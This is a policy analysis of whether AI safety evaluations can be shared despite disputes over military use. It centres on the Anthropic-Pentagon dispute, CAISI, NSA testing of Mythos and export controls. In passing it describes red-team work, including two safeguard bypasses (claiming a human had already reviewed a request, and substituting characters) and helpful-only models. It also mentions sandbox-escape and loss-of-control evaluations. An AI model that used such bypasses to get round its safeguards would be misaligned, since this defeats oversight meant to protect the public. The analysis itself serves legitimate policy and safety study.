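Economists call knowledge that reduces a shared risk a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily keep others from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether the idea fits AI safety, drawing on lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. A published finding about a model's weakness fits it well. The theory also predicts that parties will produce too little of such knowledge even when they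 are on good terms, because each can wait for someone else to pay for the testing. A shortage of shared results is therefore weak evidence that a dispute over uses has hindered sharing.

The comparison with aircraft makers is useful but limited. Boeing and Airbus both build military aircraft, and people can report a crack in an airliner's wing without first agreeing on who should own fighter jets. But a government may want to use the same AI model for office work and war, whereas airliners and fighters are different machines. Knowing that a model can plan a cyberattack also directly helps someone who wants to carry one out, while knowing why an airliner crashed is of little use to someone who wants to bomb a city.

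The Singapore group was also writing about competition, and it left AI policy out of its scope. Boeing and Airbus want the same customers, so their example doesn't show whether a developer that objects to mass surveillance should cooperate with a side it thinks is doing something wrong. The 2025 contributors, who took part as individuals, included staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean testing institutes but nobody from the American one or from a defence ministry. Their agreement is good evidence of what safety researchers think, but weaker evidence of what the people who run the disputed uses think.

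The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War despite much deeper hostility than that in disputes over AI use. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). American officials could see that an accidental detonation could start a war, whatever they thought of Soviet targets. Safety could be kept apart from the wider conflict because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. How much knowledge about AI models can be shared as safely is an open question.

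### What sharing gives away

Bucknall and colleagues took up that question for rival states and considered four risks of working together on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere or help a rival in particular. It might expose other national secrets, such as the layout of a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

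Bucknall and colleagues rated these risks for four areas of research: protocols (written procedures and agreed best practices), verification (techniques for checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research), and evaluations (the tests themselves). The table gives their ratings, with the least risky area first.

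| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

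No rating is higher than moderate, which is encouraging for anyone who favours separation, but evaluations are rated as harder to cooperate on than protocols or verification. The Singapore group cited this work when it listed certain "risk evaluations" among the areas of mutual interest, though the ratings don't quite support that optimism. They are judgements that the researchers argued from examples. The researchers also deliberately left the benefits of cooperation for later work, and a moderate risk might be well worth taking to prevent a pandemic.

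Evaluations receive a single rating, but they vary widely in how much sensitive knowledge they require. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers requires no secrets, but testing whether it can attack a power station requires people who know how to attack one, and joint work on the test may pass that knowledge on. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals can avoid this problem by concentrating on less sensitive subjects.

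This is sensible advice for states that want to begin somewhere, but sharing is easiest where the common danger is smallest. Biological and cyber risks most clearly fall on everyone, and tests for them reveal the most to a recipient who wants to do harm. The case for separation relies on the claims that the risk is common and that the knowledge gives little advantage, and these are therefore least likely to both be true in the cases that matter most.

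### The case for linkage

A test of a dangerous capability measures, almost by definition, how useful a model is to an attacker. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. The definition does not cover actual harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and whether a filter catches the answer. A regulator would read a high score as a warning, but a military cyber unit could read it as evidence that the model would be useful in its own operations.

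Safety testing methods are useful to attackers too. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to get its best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and became a valuable evaluation technique. Some developers have since built the instruction into their models' standing instructions. Someone who wants to create a dangerous capability can also use a good test to measure progress in training. The 2025 Singapore text warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The matching passage from the 2026 meeting calls better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest and drops the warning, although elicitation had not become any safer.

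Safety testing is also linked to disputes over use because useful testing needs deep access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the ability to retrain the model. With shallower access, tests are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Testers also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

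Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the deep access that the company gave to the two government institutes. Anthropic shared early versions of the filters it was building for its models. It also supplied models at every level of protection, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The testers also received the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed list of prohibited requests and the filters' live scores for each attempt, and the teams spoke daily at critical times.

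According to Anthropic, this openness let the testers focus on likely weak points. Government staff also brought knowledge of intelligence analysis and cybersecurity that the company lacked. One of the attacks they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that weakness alone would have left similar ones open. Anthropic had reasons to praise its government partners, and it doesn't compare these results with what the same testers would have found through shallow access. But a company has little reason to invent serious flaws in its own filters, so the account is fairly strong evidence that the testing was useful.

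The same kinds of access would interest a military customer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a "helpful-only" model, one that does not refuse requests, to assist a cyberattack, but they treat this as an extreme case. A use dispute creates a more likely risk that involves no malice. A testing institute could pass the model to a military agency of the same government, which could lawfully use it for something the developer prohibits.

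Deep access and operational access still differ. Charnock and colleagues classify querying a helpful-only model as black-box access, so a tester can have a model without refusals while seeing none of its internals. Another tester might study the internals of a fully safeguarded model and gain nothing of military use, as long as the tester cannot retrain it. Military use depends on the absence of refusals, the freedom to choose tasks and enough running time to complete them. A developer can limit these with accounts that expire, records of every query and an interface that never releases the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues think that such safeguards, many of them already common in other industries, can probably manage the security risks. However, they were mainly considering leaks and theft, and a government that wants to use the model for operations may openly ask for different terms.

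Another suggestion is to match the depth of testers' access to the danger a model may pose. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable model might require white-box access. By that reasoning, testers need the deepest access to the models that armies will want most.

The worry that testing will be taken as approval is harder to check. A developer can advertise that its model has been through a government's tests, and Nick Patience's phrase "political insurance" suggests that this would matter to buyers. A government can likewise cite its testing agreements as proof that it uses AI responsibly. Both would be claiming more than the tests established, but a plain public statement of what the testers examined helps correct that impression.

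A more serious form of the worry is that testing can help make a model usable for a purpose its developer opposes. Suppose a developer refuses to let its model select targets because the model makes too many mistakes. Each round of testing that leads to a fix weakens that objection. A developer concerned only about reliability should be pleased, but one that believes machines should never decide to kill would have helped build what it opposes. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because its models were unreliable, so it could consistently help test them for that use while refusing to help with mass surveillance.

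The last argument for linkage is that it gives developers bargaining power. A developer can normally withdraw from the US centre's voluntary agreements without breaking the law. A government in a dispute can change the law, buy from a competitor or exclude the developer from its supply chain. The developer can sue and complain in public, as Anthropic did, but otherwise has little to bargain with except things the government wants, such as testing. If it promises to continue testing whatever happens, it gives up some of that bargaining power and gets nothing in return. A small country with skilled testers and no leading AI company might reason the same way about its expertise.

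Withholding a model from safety testing gives a developer little leverage in a dispute over use, and it mainly affects people who don't decide the dispute. A civilian testing centre doesn't write the Pentagon's contracts, and a department that wants a model without restrictions may not mind much if biologists elsewhere lose access to it. Withholding also harms the developer, because flaws that government experts would have found remain unfixed while criminals keep looking for them. Stronger parties can also tie safety cooperation to disputes over use, perhaps more effectively. A government could refuse to share what it knows about threats until the developer accepts its terms on military use. If this tactic became normal, weaker parties would probably be subjected to it more often than they could use it.

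### Two tests compared

A testing institute that wants to know whether a model resists misuse might write several hundred requests that the developer prohibits and put them to the model directly. Its staff would then repeat the requests using jailbreaks, which phrase or disguise a request so that the safeguards don't stop it. They would count how often the model gives real help. The tests would produce a failure rate and a collection of working attacks.

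A model's failure rate is fairly safe to share, but the attacks used to test it are not. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends against assuming that everything should be open. It suggests releasing material such as overall results, broad types of attack and sanitised examples. Whether to release more detail would depend on how severe the weakness is, whether anyone can patch it and how well the attack works on other models.

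Tests that look for attacks on a model are well suited to being kept apart from disputes over use. The developer wants to see the attacks so that it can block them, and so do other developers whose models have the same weaknesses. Once the developer has fixed a weakness, the attack that exposed it loses most of its value. Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can repair the copies already downloaded.

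In a dispute over use, a government that considers the developer's usage policy illegitimate may see a jailbreak as a way around it, and its staff could learn from the detailed list of prohibited requests what the safeguards are meant to stop. The temptation is probably small, because a commander would be unwise to build an operation on a jailbreak that the developer could soon block, and the government can seek the same freedom by contract. However, a jailbreak would keep working on a classified system until the next version arrived, because Anthropic cannot alter a model there after delivery.

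Suppose the institute wants to know how well the model finds flaws in software. The testers ask for a version with reduced safeguards and give it source code, tools for running and inspecting programs, and several hours to work. The simplest method is to use old code with flaws that engineers have already fixed, because the testers know the right answers and a success creates no new danger. But the model may have read about those flaws in training, in which case the score partly measures memory. *FUSE* warns that this problem, known as contamination, complicates any fixed set of questions. Testers can avoid it by using current software, but this makes the test more dangerous as well as more accurate, because every success reveals a flaw that nobody has fixed.

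The testers can report each flaw to the people who maintain the software, and everyone who uses the software benefits from the repair. This part of the work supports keeping testing separate from disputes over use. But the model's skill remains, and anyone who keeps the reduced-safeguard version and the tools can use them to attack an adversary's network the next day. Two governments that spy on each other both want flaws in their own systems fixed and flaws in the other's left alone. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos while the Pentagon was still excluding its maker, which suggests that a strong cyber model can be very valuable to a government even during a dispute with the developer.

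### How the arguments fare at each level of sharing

Published results are the easiest to keep apart from a dispute because anyone can use them and nobody can attach conditions to them after publication. A developer or government can use them as leverage only by threatening not to publish. Results on misuse resistance nearly always give rivals little advantage. The same is true of most capability scores, since a rival with access to the released model could measure many of them itself.

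Sharing private results depends more on who receives them. Most of the risk in sharing a report on failed safeguards ends once they are fixed, but a report on which attack methods a model handles best stays useful to an attacker for longer.

Test methods should be treated differently depending on how risky they are to share. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general software for running evaluations, such as UK AISI's Inspect and the Singaporean Project Moonshot, which the international network of institutes used together in a pilot exercise. Sharing the questions and elicitation techniques for biological or cyber tests is riskier. Parties in a dispute could share the software and each write their own sensitive questions, but their results would then be harder to compare.

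The comparison with Boeing and Airbus fits incident reports best. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment, other developers' systems may do the same, and a description of the failure helps those developers more than it helps an attacker. The comparison does not fit reports that would reveal a military operation.

Pre-release access gives the recipient an advantage over its rivals as well as knowledge about risk. Withholding access is also most effective as a bargaining tactic before release, because testing that starts afterward comes too late to affect the release. Such a delay harms the public, even if it suits both the developer and the government.

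Sharing a model with reduced safeguards gives away a significant capability if the model is good at finding software flaws, although both sides still face the risk that the testers want to measure. Keeping safety testing apart from disputes over use then depends on keeping the model with the testers, for example by limiting its use to testing, or on methods that let one side check a result without trusting the other.

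A developer that insists on such terms makes its cooperation conditional only on what happens to the model it hands over, and does not require the government to give up surveillance or autonomous weapons elsewhere. This addresses the fear that testing access will turn into operational access. It also avoids the main drawback of linkage, which is that a dispute over one use can end unrelated testing. It gives the developer no leverage over the dispute itself, but for most kinds of sharing that seems acceptable because the leverage is so weak.

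### Models in military and diplomatic service

Safety evaluations can be shared despite disputes over use only if they exist, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they do for models that governments use in war and diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that states want to conceal which tasks they give to AI systems and what standards they apply, while vendors have commercial and contractual reasons not to reveal where their models failed. They define foreign policy broadly, to include crisis response and the use of force.

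The two researchers measured the gap by screening 79,954 records, nearly all of them papers, from 2018 to April 2026. They found 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy, about 0.015 per cent. Five dealt with real-world matters such as the risk that language models will escalate a conflict, or their bias in territorial disputes. The other seven used stand-ins, mainly the strategy games Diplomacy and Civilization. Another 413 papers covered related subjects, including cyber operations and general negotiation.

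The search relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed papers that discuss the subject only in the main text. The researchers used language models to help sort the candidates, but checked the papers they counted. The larger limitation, which Pozniak and Sania acknowledge, is that governments and vendors may run classified evaluations that no search of public papers would find. The figure of 12 therefore reflects how little outsiders can inspect, and governments may know much more.

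This secrecy can arise without a dispute over use. A foreign ministry would hide the weaknesses of its negotiating model even from allies and from a supplier it has good relations with. But secrecy makes disputes over use harder to resolve. If the Pentagon has tested Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons, for example, the results are not public, so voters and other suppliers cannot use them to judge who was right.

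Pozniak and Sania note that ministries and allied governments may rely on the same few vendors and model families, so one fault could mislead many of them at once. Allies therefore have good reason to compare test results. Even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that starts because a model misread a signal. Knowing which signals a model misreads would make both countries safer, but it would also let one deceive the other by sending those signals on purpose.

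Better testing may also make AI more effective at uses that one party rejects. Pozniak and Sania concede that evaluations of foreign-policy models could strengthen systems for coercion, deception or strategic manipulation. They still favour more testing, and want the work divided into small tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation or checking the wording of a draft agreement, with a person responsible for each decision. They would keep sensitive tests in controlled settings and use invented scenarios instead of classified data.

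Fictional scenarios are the most promising kind of test material for governments that disagree about uses to share. An institute could publish an invented crisis with its scoring rules, much as the United States once shared the design of a safety device without describing the weapon. Each defence ministry could then test its own model in private. Other governments would know that a reasonable test existed, but they would have only the ministry's word that its model had passed.

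## Whether the dispute stopped US government testing of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI remained in force after the Pentagon broke with the company. In May 2026, two months after the supply chain risk designation, a spokesperson told Axios that the centre's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). There is less public evidence that CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models than that it had an agreement to do so.

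### The agreements and their terms

The centre, then still the AI Safety Institute, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Commerce Department announced the change in May 2026 without saying when it had happened. A new agreement signed in March or April 2026 would show that both sides chose to continue during the dispute, whereas one signed in 2025 would show only that neither had since pulled out.

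On 5 May CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. NIST says developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other parts of the government may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

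A developer in a dispute with the military might worry most about the role of other agencies. An evaluator from a defence or intelligence agency could work with a version of Claude that refuses very little. In its summary of the agreements, NIST doesn't mention any rule on what that evaluator's agency may do afterwards with the model or the results, though the agreements themselves may contain a purpose limitation.

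By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This total shows that CAISI had an active testing programme that the dispute could have disrupted, but NIST doesn't break it down by developer or month, so it doesn't show whether CAISI tested Claude more or less often after February. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) gives examples from the centre's earlier work with Anthropic. Testers found that they could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

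### Testing while the ban was in force

President Trump's instruction of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology could have ended this work, since a centre that runs Claude to test it is, strictly speaking, using it. Judge Lin blocked the instruction on 26 March but delayed her order by a week to allow an appeal, so the instruction stood for about five weeks. The six-month phase-out may have let some agencies keep using the technology in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify targets. Allowing military use while forbidding testing would have been odd, but neither CAISI nor Anthropic appears to have said how the centre interpreted the instruction.

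The best way to find out is to look at Mythos Preview, the model with strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on 24 February, three days before the president's ban, and published the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, on 7 April. The ban was in force for about five of the six weeks in between, so if CAISI tested the model before the card came out, it probably did at least some of that work during the ban.

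Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists "government organizations" among the outside groups that evaluated the model. These groups examined risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation, and Anthropic used their findings in its own risk assessment. The card doesn't name CAISI there or in its description of outside tests of the model's autonomy, cyber skills and alignment, although it names the independent evaluators METR, Epoch AI and Andon Labs.

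Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the unnamed testers' private cyber ranges (simulated networks built for practice attacks) from start to finish. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (a sealed environment for running software). The summary of these tests uses the British spelling "defences", and a summary of alignment tests uses "behaviour", while Anthropic uses American spelling in the rest of the card. This is weak evidence that a British tester drafted those passages, so the card can't be used to confirm that the American centre took part.

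Anthropic published a post in 2025 about its work with CAISI and UK AISI, but the card does not name CAISI. CAISI may have asked for discretion while Anthropic was suing the government, its results may have been classified, or it may not have tested the model before release.

Press reports make the last possibility less likely. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a 21 April report on the government's cyber-defence agency, mentions that CAISI had "reportedly" been testing Mythos, but gives no source. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department on the model's capabilities. NIST stated that CAISI had evaluated advanced unreleased models. These could include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally, but NIST could also have been referring only to other companies' models. CAISI probably tested Mythos, but nobody has confirmed this as firmly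 as the spokesperson confirmed the agreement.

### Mythos at the Pentagon

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, so it offered the model to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, several agencies wanted to join, and the White House budget office told those that asked that it was looking into it. In April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. An unnamed administration official said there was progress with the White House but none with the Department of War.

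The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, was already using Mythos Preview, according to two unnamed sources cited by Axios. One of them said that use had spread more widely in the department. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model.

Better evidence of the NSA's access to Mythos came in June from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) also gives a correction from an unnamed US official, which The Economist's defence editor passed on. The official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised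 testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. The accounts differ on how alarming the result was, but in both the NSA ran Mythos against government systems. The evidence for its access therefore no longer comes only from anonymous sources.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had to explain how his department could work with a model from a company it had excluded. MeriTalk reports that he said in May that Anthropic would not be a Pentagon vendor but that its Mythos model was a "national security moment". *Pentagon CTO Confirms Anthropic's Mythos Remains a Supply Chain Risk*, ThreatCluster's summary of other outlets' reporting, says he described any use as being for analysis, not operations. But CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps* reports that he told a Washington conference on 12 May that the Pentagon was deploying the model to find and patch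 flaws across the government.

These statements make more sense if Michael was distinguishing between kinds of use, rather than between evaluating a model and using it. An analyst who runs Mythos against a Pentagon network does both, learning how well the model attacks and finding flaws to fix. On that reading, the department would accept Anthropic's help in defending its networks for a few months, but would not build the company's models into the systems it fights with.

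Anthropic's terms limited its partners to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity, and its usage policy still applied. The official behind the correction said the NSA's red teams had access through Glasswing. If they received the standard terms, part of the Pentagon accepted a much tighter restriction on Mythos than the two Hegseth had refused on Claude. Perhaps nobody minded because the testers only wanted to do defensive work. That would suggest the Pentagon can accept a supplier's restriction when it doesn't block anything the Pentagon plans to do.

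The NSA reportedly lost some of its access for a different reason. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted some safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to trusted partners. Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions. The official who corrected Warner said that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos as well. According to GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later restored access for certain trusted partners and said that Anthropic had worked with the government on the risks. His department didn't specify how many organisations would get access or how it had chosen them.

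Those accounts attribute the controls to national security concerns about the models and do not link the controls to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons, so the episode is poor evidence that the dispute over use caused harm. However, the government's testers depended on the same private programme for access as everyone else, so the controls cut them off too.

Meanwhile the Pentagon kept replacing Claude. By September Michael said that 90 per cent of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). CAISI still kept its agreement with Anthropic, and the NSA tried out the company's most capable models, which suggests that government testing did not depend on the Pentagon remaining a satisfied customer.

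### The removal of Collin Burns and other costs

In April the administration made Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, director of CAISI and pushed him out after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic because of the dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job.

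Several outlets report the removal, and there is little reason to doubt it. The motive is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from press accounts of what officials thought. Even without a dispute, a government might reasonably hesitate to let a company's former employee oversee tests of its models. But Burns had given up the equity, and whoever hired him presumably knew where he had worked. If the Post is right, this is the clearest harm the dispute did to the US testing system. CAISI lost a director who knew firsthand how two leading developers build their models, and other researchers from Anthropic now had a reason not to apply.

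Chris Fall replaced Burns and led CAISI when it announced the May agreements. He resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The dispute may explain why CAISI needed a second director in April, but no public evidence links it to Fall's resignation.

The dispute also created legal uncertainty, since without the ban there would have been no court order to interpret. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, describe agencies that were eager for the model in June while the White House, after its defeat in court, gave them no direction. An agency's lawyer could read Lin's order as permission to use Anthropic's products and still worry that an appeal would reverse it. The uncertainty seems to have delayed agencies that wanted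 to use Mythos for their own defence more than it hindered CAISI.

Two unnamed sources told Axios that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos in April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency. The reason is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and had little money to spare, but Axios could not establish whether this had slowed it down. The White House also blocked Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, a concern unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

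### The NSA as a tester

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the lead in testing models for cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Both matter to the NSA because it protects government networks and spies on foreign ones.

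The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set up the system. They had to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. He must consult CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers, but need not consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Commerce has only a consultative role in designing the system. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that officials added this role after a draft in May.

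Participation works in three steps, all of them voluntary:

- a developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- if it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it;
- the developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval before release. It also makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use. Depending on what those requirements say, the reference to use could limit the purposes for which the government may use a model. That would matter a great deal to a developer that doesn't want the NSA to turn a test copy into a working tool.

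The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A White House official said that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said that his agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, leaving it unclear whether Anthropic had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

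If Anthropic does join, the NSA, an agency of the department that excluded the company, will judge its models. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to this arrangement for any developer. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MITRE's. Their staff could catch technical errors, but the centres she names already work under Pentagon contracts, so they would do less to reassure a company in a dispute with the Pentagon.

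The dispute is probably not why the NSA has this role. The agency specialises in cyber capabilities, the framework applies to every developer, and Tom's Hardware and SecureWorld report that Mythos prompted the administration to consider reviewing models before release. But the order weakens one protection for Anthropic. Under the 2024 agreements, its main government tester was a civilian centre in a different department from the customer Anthropic was in dispute with, which may no longer be the case for cyber tests.

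Reports from different unnamed officials broadly agree that CAISSI has moved closer to the White House, so the shift is likely, though its exact form is unclear. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, said that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. According to CNA, the three senior officials due to move there under the October plan would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, in about April, the month Burns was removed and Mythos was announced.

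Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought the change could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The halt affects everyone who relied on the published results, including Anthropic's rivals, and no source attributes it to the dispute over permitted uses.

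The new reporting line could help or hurt Anthropic. Cairncross has worked with the company, as one of the officials who negotiated wider civilian access to Mythos in April. But the same White House told every agency to drop Anthropic in February, and Michael now sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. Another dispute over contract terms would reach CAISSI's managers faster than the last one did.

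### Why testing continued

Officials may have kept testing Anthropic's models because they thought safety evaluations should be kept separate from contract disputes, or because Mythos was too important to ignore. The second explanation has more support. Michael said publicly that Mythos was particularly good at finding and patching flaws, even though he had strong reason to play down his department's need for Anthropic. A defence official told Axios that the contract talks had continued only because "these guys are that good". The April negotiations were about Mythos, and the administration's treatment of Burns that month suggests that officials were not determined to keep the dispute away from the testing centre.

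Some evidence suggests that officials also supported testing on principle. A second administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, but said that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model". The testing was also part of a standing programme, which an office tends to continue until ordered to stop. CAISI had its agreement with Anthropic long before Mythos existed, and it signed similar ones with companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon.

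The courts and Anthropic also had a part in this. Lin's order removed the obvious legal obstacle when it took effect in early April, so CAISI could then test a model without defying the president. Anthropic could have withdrawn from its voluntary agreement but did not. It had a good reason to stay, because a company the government accuses of being a potential saboteur gains from letting government experts examine its models.

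These explanations have different implications for testing once Mythos is no longer exceptional. Michael called Anthropic's lead temporary and expected comparable models from OpenAI, xAI and Google soon. If that lead protected the testing, officials will have less reason to resist the next attempt to cut Anthropic off, whereas a settled policy of testing every model would survive. The most useful evidence would be a list of the Anthropic models that CAISI tested in March 2026, before the government was worried about Mythos. Without it, a developer with a less remarkable model cannot safely assume that its testing agreement would survive a similar dispute.

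## How allied governments' access to models was affected

In 2026, the US government twice kept new American AI models from allied governments. In June, the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. In September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. Most of the evidence points to causes other than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although that dispute was in court both times.

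### The June export controls

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing. UK AISI had already tested both. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both before release.

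At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to the two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Allied governments could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

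The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, explains its legal basis. The department relied on its powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It had never before treated a model as controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The order covers every foreigner in the world, including British officials. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a requirement that broad on those grounds, though it accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want these models.

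The letter did not explain the security concern. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that Anthropic understood the government to have learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get from other models on the market.

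Officials also had an older complaint, according to a Washington Post report that The Spokesman-Review carried as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get advanced access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off its access, but by then some officials were considering export controls. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying that it had not withheld the name and that nobody had threatened controls before 12 June.

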